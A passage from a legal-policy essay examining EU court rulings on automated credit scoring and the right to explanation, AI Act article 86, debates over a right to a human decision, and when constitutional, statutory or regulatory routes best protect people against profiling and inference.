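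The judges observed that the GDPR doesn't define "decision" and read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Where a score plays such a determining role, the judges held, calculating it is an automated decision. Otherwise the agency wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation, because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have given her one, because it didn't know how the agency had reached the score. The judges also held that article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court of Justice's first chance to interpret the article.

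Scholars still disputed what kind of explanation people could demand. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which has no binding force of its own. Article 15, which is binding, gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and two colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, and others disagreed. The best argument for reading such a right into the text, given in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), is that people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

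The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, although her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one more year at her address. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against hers.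 The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's rule that normally refused access where it would reveal a trade secret.

These rulings gave people rights they could use without any new legislation. Extending a right works better when the law already sets out the details, and these judges could draw on a definition of profiling, a right of access and an authority that handles complaints. Chile's judges had a paragraph that included none of these.

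The process was still slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, the court answered five years later, and the case then went back to Germany. The rulings also don't cover decisions in which a human really weighs the score. A bank whose staff read the score alongside payslips, and sometimes approve people with low scores, could argue that article 22 doesn't apply.

For those cases the legislature has created a new right. Article 86 of the AI Act, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses alongside the two rulings, lets a person ask the organisation using a listed high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have relied on the system's output, but a human may have made it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody knows how well this right works. The right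 resembles Florida's statute on deepfakes more than Chile's amendment, because it specifies who owes what to whom.

### Proposals for a right to a human decision

Some proposals go further and would let people insist that a human decides. The White House's non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative, where appropriate. Supporters argue that a person can consider reasons an automated system wasn't designed to handle, and can be held accountable for ignoring them.

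In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, criticised the idea of such a right because people can be biased, tired and inconsistent, and their reasoning is often as opaque as a machine's. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Ben Green argued in 2022 that officials asked to oversee government algorithms often defer to a wrong recommendation or override a correct one, so a rule requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable.

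In the Austrian customer's case, a phone company employee could have reviewed her application, but would have had little reason to depart from Dun & Bradstreet's assessment without knowing how it was reached. An explanation would have helped both the customer and the employee. Human review is valuable when the reviewer has the information and authority to change the result. Article 22 already provides for human intervention after many automated decisions, so requiring a human to decide from the start would mostly add cost. The exception is decisions such as prison sentences, where many people think a human should take responsibility even if a machine would be more accurate. Evidence about accuracy can't refute that view, because it is a moral claim.

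For automated decisions, the evidence favours extending detailed rules and adding narrow duties to explain. These gains are no safer from legislators than the rules on sensitive data. For a few months, the Commission's Omnibus proposal could have undone part of what judges had built, through ordinary legislation. According to EDRi (2026), it would have stopped framing article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions and loosened the test of when a contract makes an automated decision necessary. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the member states dropped the change to the article's structure from their first draft, and the June list of GDPR amendments has no change to article 22.

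### When each route looks better

A new constitutional right looks justified when the threat comes from the state and existing guarantees don't cover it. Suppose police buy browsing records and infer people's political beliefs from them. Consumer privacy statutes often exempt public bodies. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court held that people generally lose constitutional protection for records they give to a company, though it made an exception in 2018 for long-term phone location data. An amendment requiring a warrant before the state infers a person's beliefs would change the law in this situation, while adding another category to a list of sensitive data would not. The amendment should describe what the state learns rather than the device it uses, because wording like Chile's reference to brain activity wouldn't clearly cover browsing records.

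Judges who read old guarantees narrowly may read new ones narrowly too, and a constitutional amendment locks in its drafters' guesses about technology for decades. A specific rule with a warrant requirement is harder for judges to narrow than a general principle, but it will also become outdated sooner.

Narrow statutory rights for individuals suit harms that people notice, such as a refused loan or a fake video. But few people will spend years in court over a €10 phone contract, so these rights can end up protecting mainly people who are unusually persistent. Minimum damages and free complaints to an authority reduce this problem, but they also lead to more claims over trivial breaches.

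Where a privacy statute already imposes suitable duties, the easiest improvement is to add a category of data to it. This works for stored brain recordings and would work for inferred distress. Its weakness is that it relies on consent, and people agree to things they haven't read. A company can also rename a category of inferred data or avoid naming it, as the supplement seller could.

A ban makes more sense when consent shouldn't settle the matter and legislators can describe the act precisely. Selling to people because software has classed them as ill is a good candidate. A serious objection is that the same inference can help people. A chatbot that detects signs of depression might direct someone to a doctor, and a company might use the same signs to sell online therapy. A ban on the inference would stop both. Legislators could instead ban its use in selling, but they would need an exception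 for health care, and supplement sellers would try to qualify for it.

Hidden harms, such as covert persuasion, secret profiling and the sale of headset recordings, call for a regulator or independent auditors, who can investigate without waiting for a complaint. This work requires money, technical staff and political independence, and several of the authorities that would do it already lack enough of at least one of these. An individual right to sue is still useful as a fallback for cases that come to light.
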